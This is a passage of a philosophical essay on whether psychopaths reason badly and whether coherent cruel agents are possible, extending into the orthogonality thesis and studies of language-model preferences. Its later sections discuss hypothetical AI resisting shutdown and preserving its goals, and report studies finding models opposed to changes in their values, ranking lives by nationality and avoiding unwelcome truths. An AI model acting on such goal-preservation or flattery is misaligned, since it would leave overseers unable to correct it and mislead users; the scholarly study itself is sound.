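Doubts about the popular picture have since grown. Sackris counts a 2020 systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths, *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, among the works that question whether psychopaths are morally impaired. Larsen also examined decades of Canadian studies and found little evidence for common beliefs about psychopathy, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’*. In a University of Chicago podcast about his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, he complains that the word's many popular connotations now get in the way of scientific work.

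Brain scans haven't settled the question either. Some researchers have blamed the disorder on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions. Sackris reports that a 2019 meta-analysis of scanning studies found reduced activity there and that a 2022 one didn't, although they had 16 publications in common. *Distinct neuronal patterns of positive and negative moral processing in psychopathy* (2016), by Fede and colleagues, is perhaps the scanning study that bears most directly on moral judgement. It involved 245 male prisoners, and the psychopaths were more likely than the others to label words for wrong acts "not wrong". This is some evidence against the claim that their moral judgements are normal, though the scans showed nothing unusual in the amygdala.

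### Can someone know that murder is wrong without appreciating it?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the forced-choice experiment, thinks that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes newer experiments in which he and his collaborators tested prisoners' automatic reactions. Seeing a word like "murder" makes most people quicker to respond negatively to whatever comes next. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed this effect, but it was much weaker or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, who still reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

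The method tries to separate what someone deliberately judges from what he can't help. In a typical task of this kind, a man sees "murder" flash up, followed by a second word, and has to say whether the second word names something wrong. Let C be the chance that he succeeds in judging the second word on its own, and A the chance that he says "wrong" when he doesn't succeed. Then:

- If the second word is "theft", he says "wrong" with probability C + (1 − C)A.
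- If the second word is "baking", he says "wrong" with probability (1 − C)A.

Suppose he says "wrong" 90 per cent of the time for "theft" and 30 per cent of the time for "baking". Subtracting gives C = 0.6, so A = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If A is lower when the first word is neutral, such as "table", then "murder" automatically affects his answers.

This method is useful for studying psychopaths, who lie a lot, because the reaction it measures takes less than a second and is hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths don't make moral judgements the way other people do, and that courts should treat them like defendants who can't appreciate that their acts are wrong. He would still confine them securely.

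It is less clear that an automatic reaction is part of understanding. A detective who reads the word "murder" many times a day may stop reacting to it but still know what is wrong with murder. The missing reaction could equally mean that psychopaths understand the word but don't care. If we assume that appreciating a wrong requires recoiling from it, the experiment shows only that psychopaths don't recoil, and the conclusion that they don't appreciate wrongs depends on that assumption.

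A 1997 experiment by Blair and colleagues is open to the same two readings. They measured how much psychopathic men sweated when they looked at pictures. The men reacted less than others to crying faces, but just as much to a snake or a shark's open mouth. This fits the idea that other people's distress has little effect on them, but the experiment didn't measure what they think about causing it.

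### What a prisoner's answers can tell us

Prisoners have good reason to give the answers people expect, since a parole board may one day read their files. Cima and colleagues tried to guard against lying by also asking direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal. The psychopaths' answers were about as good as everyone else's. But this doesn't rule out lying, since about a fifth of them were detained for theft and would have known what they were supposed to say about stealing.

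SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits give unusual answers to a wider range of moral questions than adults do. They may grow out of this, or they may just get better at telling people what they want to hear. (In the two samples of adolescents that Marshall and colleagues included, the more psychopathic ones actually reasoned better, so the evidence about young people is mixed too.)

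The worry about expected answers is less serious for unfamiliar dilemmas, because it isn't obvious what a parole board would want to hear about pushing a man off a footbridge. However, a person can work out how others would judge an unfamiliar case without judging it that way himself. For example, an atheist who grew up in a religious family can often predict which films his grandmother will think sinful.

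"He knows that it's wrong" could mean that he condemns the act or only that he knows other people do. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes an online experiment with American workers that tried to separate the two meanings. The researchers asked some participants whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people know society's standards perfectly well but don't share them, psychopathy should affect answers only to the first question. It seems to have had some effect on both, which suggests a slightly poorer grasp of what society condemns as well as different personal standards, at least among people who do online surveys.

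People who take part in prison studies are also unusual, because they committed crimes, got caught and agreed to talk to psychologists. A psychopath as careful as Caligula would probably not be among them. Young and colleagues tested only white men, because earlier findings about white psychopathic prisoners hadn't held up among Black ones. That is a good reason to limit the sample, but also a reason to hesitate before generalizing about psychopaths.

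These studies can test Cleckley's comparison of psychopathy with colour-blindness. A colour-blind man can learn that the top traffic light is red, but he will make mistakes when sorting unfamiliar apples by colour. If the comparison holds, psychopaths should make similar mistakes when they judge new stories about coffee and poison, but mostly they don't. They rate attempted poisonings almost exactly as other prisoners do, and when they differ about accidents, their judgements are defensible.

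A defender of Cleckley could reply that psychopaths have only learned that people condemn whoever means to cause harm, and can apply this rule to new stories without seeing anything wrong with harm. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopaths may get the ordinary cases right by relying on intention. But a rule that works this well is a large part of other people's moral knowledge too, so someone who has it isn't morally blind in the way Cleckley thought. Psychopaths are probably less moved by other people's suffering, as the popular picture has it, but contrary to that picture, they probably can tell which acts are wrong. It remains uncertain how often they themselves condemn those acts.

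## Whether psychopaths reason badly, and what follows for moral rationalism

Some philosophers think the real problem with psychopaths is that they are bad at working out what to do, even when they know an act is wrong. These philosophers are defending moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that wrongdoing always involves some failure to reason well.

In the early 2000s, Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths threaten this view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

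1. Psychopaths differ from other people in their moral judgements and conduct.
2. Their reasoning seems intact.
3. Their emotional responses to other people's suffering are impaired.
4. So ordinary morality depends on emotion, and not on reason alone.

Nichols thinks ordinary morality combines knowledge of rules with a feeling, something like empathy, that moves people to follow them. He drew partly on Blair's early work with psychopaths, which later experiments have made less convincing.

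The premise about emotion is also open to doubt. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, a meta-analysis of eight studies, found almost no correlation between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness (−0.01, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). But Nichols's argument requires only that psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress, and there is better evidence for that. In 2013, Jean Decety and colleagues showed psychopathic men pictures of people in painful situations. Brain areas linked with empathy responded almost normally when the men imagined the pain happening to themselves, but weakly when they imagined it happening to someone else.

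Rationalists have mostly attacked the premise that psychopaths reason well.

### The case that psychopaths reason badly

Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, replies that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. She had already argued that psychopaths don't understand what ends are or what reasons ends generate. A man with this defect might say he wants to be a doctor and then drop out of medical school because a lecture bored him. He gives his own ends so little weight that it isn't surprising he gives other people's none. He seems closer to Jeremy, the student who never gets round to revising, than to the ideally coherent Caligula.

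Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, also argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. She lists requirements of practical rationality, including that people take the means to their ends and that the foreseeable results of their actions fit what they were trying to achieve. Robert Hare describes a psychopath who was buying beer for a party, found he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned the shopkeeper. If he wanted a pleasant evening, the foreseeable results of the attack did not fit that aim. May, in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, retells Hare's story of a burglar who beat an elderly householder unconscious and then napped on the sofa, where the police found him.

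These stories are weak evidence, because people rarely record the times when a psychopath acts sensibly, such as by going home for a forgotten wallet. But they suggest how poor reasoning could lead to cruelty. Maibom thinks that someone fixed on a goal may overlook everything else, including the welfare of anyone in the way.

### A card game that gets worse

Psychologists have tested how well psychopaths learn from bad results. In 1957, David Lykken gave people a maze of 20 choices, each with four levers. One lever moved them on, and one of the three wrong levers gave them an electric shock. Psychopaths were more likely than others to keep pressing the levers that shocked them.

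Joseph Newman and colleagues designed a card game in 1987 to test whether people can stop doing something that used to be rewarded. Each player starts with ten chips worth money and a pack of 100 cards on a computer screen. Before each card, he chooses whether to play or quit. He wins a chip if the card is an ace or a picture card and loses one if it is a number card. The experimenters stack the pack so that the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until winning is impossible.

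If the chance of winning is p, a player expects to gain 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 chips over ten cards. That is a gain of eight chips at the start, when p is 0.9, and a loss of ten at the end, when p is 0. Including the ten chips he began with, his expected total depends on when he quits:

| Cards played before quitting | Expected chips |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 28 |
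| 80 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 |

A sensible player quits around the middle. Psychopaths tended to keep playing longer than non-psychopaths, even as they lost chips. But when the experimenters showed players their earnings and made them pause before each choice, psychopaths did as well as everyone else.

In the Iowa gambling task, people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but have occasional heavy losses, so they lose $25 a card on average. The other two gain an average of $25 a card. Psychopaths drew too often from the losing decks.

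Not every experiment finds a difference in performance. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested two groups of students, 43 in one and 55 in the other, who had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Students with more psychopathic traits did no worse than the rest. They did seem to learn differently, according to a model in which people revise the value V they expect from a choice after seeing the actual result r:

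new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α measures how much one result changes what a person expects. Suppose someone expects to lose ten points and loses none. If α is 0.5, his expectation rises from −10 to −5, but if α is 0.2, it rises only to −8. In the part of the task that involved losses, the students with more psychopathic traits had a lower learning rate for results that were better than expected. They were slower to learn how to avoid losses, but not slow enough to hurt their performance.

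Researchers disagree about whether the problem is confined to punishment. In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022) found that unpleasant cues, which normally make people hold back, did so less in violent offenders with psychopathic tendencies. But K. S. Blair, James Blair and others (2006) reported that psychopaths made worse decisions from information about rewards as well as punishments.

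It is also unclear how many of these problems are specific to psychopaths. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, point out that offenders with antisocial personality disorder, many of whom aren't psychopaths, also have impairments in planning and self-control. Psychopathic traits may also differ in how they affect reasoning. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, a study of 214 men, reports that those with a more impulsive lifestyle tended to spend less time thinking before starting a planning task. Philosophers are usually more interested in men who feel nothing for their victims, and those men needn't be impulsive.

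### Missing the facts or ignoring them

Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, argue that the experiments don't show that psychopaths fail to take the means to their ends. A participant who plays too many cards makes a mistake, but he isn't necessarily irrational, because Maibom's rule about means covers only those in a person's power. A blind man who chooses apples by taste isn't irrational for ignoring their colour, even though most shoppers would use it. Likewise, we can't infer what was in a psychopath's power from what other prisoners managed to do, so we have to know what he was able to notice.

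Jurjako and Malatesti imagine a colour-blind woman playing a game in which she should touch yellow circles and avoid red squares. The background is green, so she can't see the squares and never touches them. If the experimenter reverses the rules, she will do badly because she can't see the squares she should now touch, not because her reasoning is faulty.

They think psychopaths are in a similar position, and the two leading theories of psychopathic learning support them. Newman holds that psychopaths have difficulty shifting their attention away from what they are already focused on. James Blair holds that they don't form the emotional associations that mark some options as bad. On either theory, the card player may not register that he has started losing. Newman's theory also explains why psychopaths sometimes do better than other people. In one experiment, participants had to respond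 to the middle letter in a row such as GGGAGGG. When a cue showed them where to look, the surrounding letters distracted psychopaths less than non-psychopaths.

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, look more like real cases of irrationality. When experimenters reversed the rewards in one task, some of these patients said "they've switched!" but kept making the choices that now lost them points. If psychopaths did the same, Maibom would have a strong case. Jurjako and Malatesti suggest asking psychopaths to describe what they notice during the task.

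Jurjako and Malatesti seem to be right that failing to notice a fact is different from ignoring it. But rationality may also require some effort to notice things. Psychopaths play well when someone makes them pause, so a psychopath who knows he keeps losing money has a reason to pause even if nobody tells him to. Jurjako and Malatesti reply that instructions change the task and how players attend to it, so playing well with instructions doesn't show what he could have noticed without them. That may excuse him during the game, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who has made the same sort of mistake for 20 years and knows it.

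Maibom could still be right that narrow attention makes psychopaths more dangerous. But a psychopath who hurts people because he doesn't notice their interests is evidence for rationalism only if not noticing them is a failure of reason.

A defect that someone can't help may also affect how much we should blame him. David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they therefore aren't criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that this argument either shifts the meaning of its main terms or conflicts with the evidence. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy argues that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the content needed to justify full blame. Others use laboratory findings to argue that psychopaths should be excused. Jurjako and Malatesti reply, in *Neuropsychology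 and the Criminal Responsibility of Psychopaths*, that an excuse would require incapacities that appear across many contexts, and that the data don't show any. This seems a sensible standard for a court, since someone who does badly on a laboratory card task can still know what will happen if he hits another person.

### Three claims about morality and reason

Nichols's argument can seem to settle several questions at once, but the evidence bears differently on three separate claims:

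- Moral judgement needs emotion.
- Judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. Philosophers call this motivational internalism.
- Wrongdoing is irrational.

The evidence may show that moral judgement needs emotion without showing that morality is special in this respect. May discusses Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who lost part of his frontal lobe to surgery for a tumour. Elliot remained intelligent but couldn't manage his time, and he lost his job. Damasio thought that such patients lack the gut feelings that help other people settle on a choice. May argues that if we need feelings even to choose apples, needing them for moral judgement too doesn't favour the view that morality rests on emotion instead of reason. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, likewise thinks rationalists should say that feelings help us respond to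 rational norms, rather than insist that psychopaths' main defect is in reasoning.

This is a good defence of rationalism against Nichols, but it doesn't help against Caligula, because he also has gut feelings and they help him decide whom to torture.

A psychopath would be a counterexample to motivational internalism if he sincerely judged theft wrong and had no motivation to avoid it. In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar doubts that psychopaths fit this description. He treats moral judgement as a natural kind, which we can investigate as chemists investigate gold, without first assuming that it must motivate. By his standard, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. They only partly grasp moral concepts, so their lack of motivation doesn't refute internalism. Kumar still thinks internalism has an empirical problem, because it can't explain their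 moral deficits.

Smith defends a weaker form of internalism, on which anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. A psychopath who judges an act right but has no motivation to do it is a counterexample only if he is otherwise rational. If Caligula makes no moral judgements, he is not a counterexample to either form.

The claim that wrongdoing is irrational matters most to the Kantian. Zarpentine uses psychopaths to argue against Smith's version of it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith holds that our reasons depend on what we would want if we were fully rational, and argues that this yields moral reasons only if all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. A fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones, deliberates correctly, and has desires he can justify as a system. Zarpentine argues that some psychopaths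 could meet these conditions and still not care about morality, so fully rational people would not reach the agreement Smith needs.

Smith can accuse such a psychopath of intellectual arrogance for sticking to his opinion about what rational people would want when nearly everyone disagrees. Zarpentine answers that the psychopath may reasonably doubt that everyone would agree, and that agreement in the past may have come more from moving stories than from reasoning. But no actual psychopath has every relevant true belief, so to know whether a fully rational one would remain indifferent, we have to imagine him, as Gibbard imagined Caligula.

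*On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at taking the means to one's ends, experiments can test the claim, but so far they haven't established it. If it means unmoved by moral reasons, calling psychopaths irrational is just another way of calling them immoral.

### From human beings to possible agents

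Suppose future experiments fully support the rationalist, finding that everyone with cruel values reasons badly and that crueller people reason worse. This still wouldn't show that a coherent Caligula is impossible. Let H(x) mean that x is human, A(x) that x is an agent, C(x) that x values cruelty above everything else, and I(x) that x is irrational. The symbol □ means "necessarily".

- What the experiments could support: ∀x ((H(x) ∧ C(x)) → I(x))
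- What the Kantian needs: □∀x ((A(x) ∧ C(x)) → I(x))

A perfect correlation between psychopathy and poor reasoning in humans might have a cause that other agents would lack. People born without any colour vision usually find daylight painfully bright, because the same fault in their eyes causes both problems. A black-and-white camera doesn't record colour either, but it lacks that fault and can work well in daylight. Similarly, a single fault in the brain might weaken both a person's concern for others and his ability to learn from losses.

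The experiments also don't test for the failure Korsgaard alleges, which is a contradiction in a person's values. A man who plays 90 cards when he should have played 50 has made an expensive mistake, but his values may be consistent. Caligula could do well on the card task and still have the contradictory values that Korsgaard attributes to him.

A more relevant experiment would test whether improving psychopaths' reasoning makes them kinder. Pausing helps them keep their chips, but someone who has learned to pause may simply become a more successful criminal. Had he paused, the man buying beer might have gone home for his wallet because he had thought about prison, rather than for the shopkeeper's sake.

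An actual psychopath who reasoned well would support the possibility of a coherent Caligula much more strongly than a psychopath who reasons badly counts against it, because whatever is actual is possible. In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Ramirez uses the example of what psychologists call successful psychopaths to argue that psychopathy isn't necessarily linked with crime. Staying out of prison doesn't prove that someone reasons well, but a psychopath who does is more likely to be found in this group than among prisoners. Suppose one of them learned quickly, planned patiently, knew exactly how much he hurt people, and still didn't care after thinking it over for years. It would then be much harder to claim that indifference to others always comes from poor reasoning, or that Caligula is as impossible as a largest prime number.

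The Kantian could reply that this man contradicts himself in a way that no test of learning or attention would detect. That reply would still depend on Korsgaard's argument or a better one.

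## Coherent hostile goals in artificial agents

The Kantian claim covers every possible agent, including machines. Even if some fault in the human brain makes cruel people reason badly, an artificial agent needn't share that fault. Philosophers who worry about advanced AI have a thesis about such agents that closely resembles the claim that Caligula is possible.

### Skill without good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the name "orthogonality thesis" for the view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines a machine much like the grass-counter, whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for a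 complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Let C(x) mean that x is ideally coherent and T(x) that x values torture above everything else. The symbol ◇ means "possibly".

- The claim about Caligula: ◇∃x (C(x) ∧ T(x))
- The orthogonality thesis: for almost any level of intelligence n and final goal g, ◇∃x (x has intelligence n ∧ x has final goal g)

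The orthogonality thesis covers far more goals, but it requires less of the agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Parfit thought it irrational to ignore agony on future Tuesdays. Bostrom can accept this, because a man with this preference could still be brilliant at planning, including scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

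Korsgaard could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still deny that a coherent Caligula is possible. She could say that a machine bent on torture is irrational because it contradicts itself, since acting for reasons already commits it to valuing its victims. But the contradiction needn't make the machine less dangerous. The Mafioso could go on killing people while knowing that he was contradicting himself, and so could a machine.

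A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be dangerous without being cruel, because it could use the material people are made of. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals, such as surviving and keeping one's present final goals, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Such a machine would therefore have a reason to stop people switching it off. De Maagt started from a similar thought, that some means serve every end, but hoped it might lead towards morality.

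These claims are about what is possible. The thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply we could easily give a machine any goal we chose.

### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of skill at reaching goals, but deny that it supports the usual argument for fearing AI. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

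1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

They think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. The first premise is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that their both enjoying the game matters more than winning, and let the child win. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given.

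Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that the machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can think far enough beyond the board to plan a massacre would stop before considering whether the massacre is a good idea.

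Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal, but would probably reach an answer we don't like. Suppose a paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch to conservation if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it for refusing and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing, but it would still base that decision on the number of paperclips.

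He also distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. The machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but whether it can conclude this depends on whether it is true by the standard the machine uses. Greater intelligence makes it harder to reach a false conclusion, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", greater intelligence won't help the machine conclude that a massacre is bad.

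This reply is much like Street's account of Caligula, whose reflection starts from his own values and so leads back to them. Häggström sees that it assumes the falsity of what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, which says that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels it to act on them. If all this were true, the machine would give up its paperclips. Häggström doubts it, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if it is false and zero if it is true. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent, which is lower than 10 per cent but hardly reassuring. Even zero may be too optimistic, because if the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might turn us into something that feels more pleasure per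 kilogram.

A Kantian constructivist doesn't need independent moral truths, because on her view the machine is already committed to morality by acting for reasons. But she would still need to show that the machine acts on that commitment, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't establish this even for human beings.

Häggström seems to be right that a machine needs only instrumental intelligence to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that such a machine could do very serious damage. However, Häggström's reply works best for a machine with one definite final goal. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they aren't sure what their final goals are. If we built a machine with a muddle of half-formed goals, it might be more like us.

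### Does learning bring morality with it?

Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that a machine might not become very intelligent without also becoming responsive to ethical considerations. An infant has to predict what the people around her will do, which means learning what they want and believe, and how they affect one another. Railton thinks she uses the same general abilities to learn about physics, language, other people, and right and wrong. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. If moral learning and general learning depend on the same abilities, we couldn't easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

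He supports this partly with evidence that psychopaths have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes. As the card game suggests, these problems may not amount to poor reasoning, and they may have a cause that machines would lack.

Railton's argument from cooperation depends less on psychopaths. Manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community that others have built, but building one that is good at finding things out takes different dispositions. Self-driving cars would learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage. He concludes that people would be worth more to intelligent machines as partners than "as peons or fodder". This may be true while machines have something to learn from us, but it gives them a reason to cooperate only with those who are useful, which is already why Caligula treats his guards well.

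Dung replied in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that arguments like Railton's confuse moral ability with moral goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no wish to act on them. If it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to replace that goal with a better one. People do revise their goals, but Dung points out that they don't revise their drive to breathe or eat, and a machine's final goal might be more like one of those drives.

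This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that knowing what is right is enough. It is less clearly an answer to Railton. He uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean a capacity to respond appropriately as well as to notice, and he thinks a machine could learn to give other people's goals weight for their own sake. Dung has shown that a machine could have the understanding without the concern. But Railton claims that the two tend to develop together, and only evidence about how machines learn could settle that.

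Dung also considers an argument that resembles the tall order. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if motivational internalism is true, it would be motivated to act on them. Both moral realism and internalism have support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this could happen. She can say that the machine wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, just as she says that an amoralist uses moral words without fully meaning them, though Dung remarks that this answer is not comforting.

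Dung's last argument is about training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and changes its behaviour to earn a higher score, and its designers can choose almost any scoring rule. A system that plays a video game may learn that it can collect points for ever by moving in circles, and become superhumanly good at it. It would then be highly skilled at pursuing a silly goal. But Dung admits that a silly scoring rule might not produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have, and that his argument may not extend to systems trained in other ways.

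Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He thinks an intelligence without values couldn't function, because it would have too many possibilities to consider and no way of telling which were relevant. But cruel values can also make things relevant. Caligula knows what to look for when he enters a dungeon, and human writing includes many people like him. Heylighen adds that the models have no drive of their own and get their goals from users, but users can have bad goals.

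### What people expect of a clever machine

Most people seem to side with Socrates and Kant on this question. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. Participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or, in some studies, a man called Tom, and rated it or him on scales from 1 to 7.

In one study, 695 people learned that experts had found the agent either very high or very low in intelligence or in morality. They expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. But "moral" might only have meant good at understanding moral rules, which intelligence should help with. So Myers and Everett ran another study with 362 people that separated moral competence, such as predicting which actions will have bad outcomes, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others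 and avoid harm. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those might be. A scientific breakthrough then made a very unintelligent agent superhumanly intelligent. On average, the ratings changed by about this much:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
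| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The change in Tom's trustworthiness could easily be due to chance, and the evidence that people found OmegaAI less dangerous was weak. When another 365 people directly rated how much the breakthrough would change the agent, they expected OmegaAI to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

People evidently infer good motives from intelligence, even when told that intelligence is only skill. Myers and Everett call this a "moral illusion", which may be slightly unfair, because a very unintelligent machine may not seem to have any motives at all, so its rating starts low and has room to rise. They acknowledge that, among the AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, someone who trusts a chatbot because it is clever may be right for the wrong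 reason, and would be mistaken to trust an equally clever model without that training.

### How coherent language models' preferences are

Researchers have begun to test whether current models have anything like a consistent set of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three comparisons can go eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time, and more capable models were generally more consistent.

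Later studies have found the same consistency in other choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six conditions on preferences, similar to those Caligula met. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, so preference cycles were rare.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think such tests are too easy, because a model can rank a fixed list consistently without having values that extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. In a made-up example, the versions might range from a river too dirty to swim in to one clean enough to drink from. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. A Caligula who failed this test might give up a banquet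 to torture ten prisoners but not to torture eleven.

The table shows how often three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, from smallest to largest, kept all seven versions in order:

| Model | Without time to reason | With time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. All these scores are far better than chance but still far from ideal coherence. Reasoning helped every model, though the largest did worse than the mid-sized one.

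So it is unclear whether coherence grows with capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers and found fewer preference cycles in the more capable ones. Their models ranged from quite weak to very strong, and part of the trend may be that weak models answer erratically. Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test and compared only fairly capable models. Both results could be right if early gains in capability remove crude contradictions but leave subtler ones.

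It is also unclear whether these preferences guide what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted 94 per cent of seven models' further choices between outcomes, but offering the models outcomes they ranked highly didn't reliably make them work harder. Caligula, by contrast, would certainly work harder for more prisoners. Wang and colleagues got closer to real choices by making models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they picked.

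The models' preferences were mostly ordinary. They avoided long, tedious jobs such as putting words in alphabetical order, and they preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice or making ethical judgements. They liked questions that led to the sort of thing they wrote when left to themselves. They disliked obscene questions and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, so the models would choose that question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. This aversion to unwelcome truths is a fault, but it is closer to a courtier's flattery than to Caligula's cruelty.

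Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force. Testing for cyclic preferences doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones, since a model that ranks lives by nationality can pass as easily as one that counts all lives equally.

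Mazeika and colleagues also asked how the models ranked futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. The larger models were more opposed to such changes, as Bostrom would predict of an agent trying to keep its goals. But their answers to questions about hypothetical futures don't show that any model has tried to stop people from changing its values.
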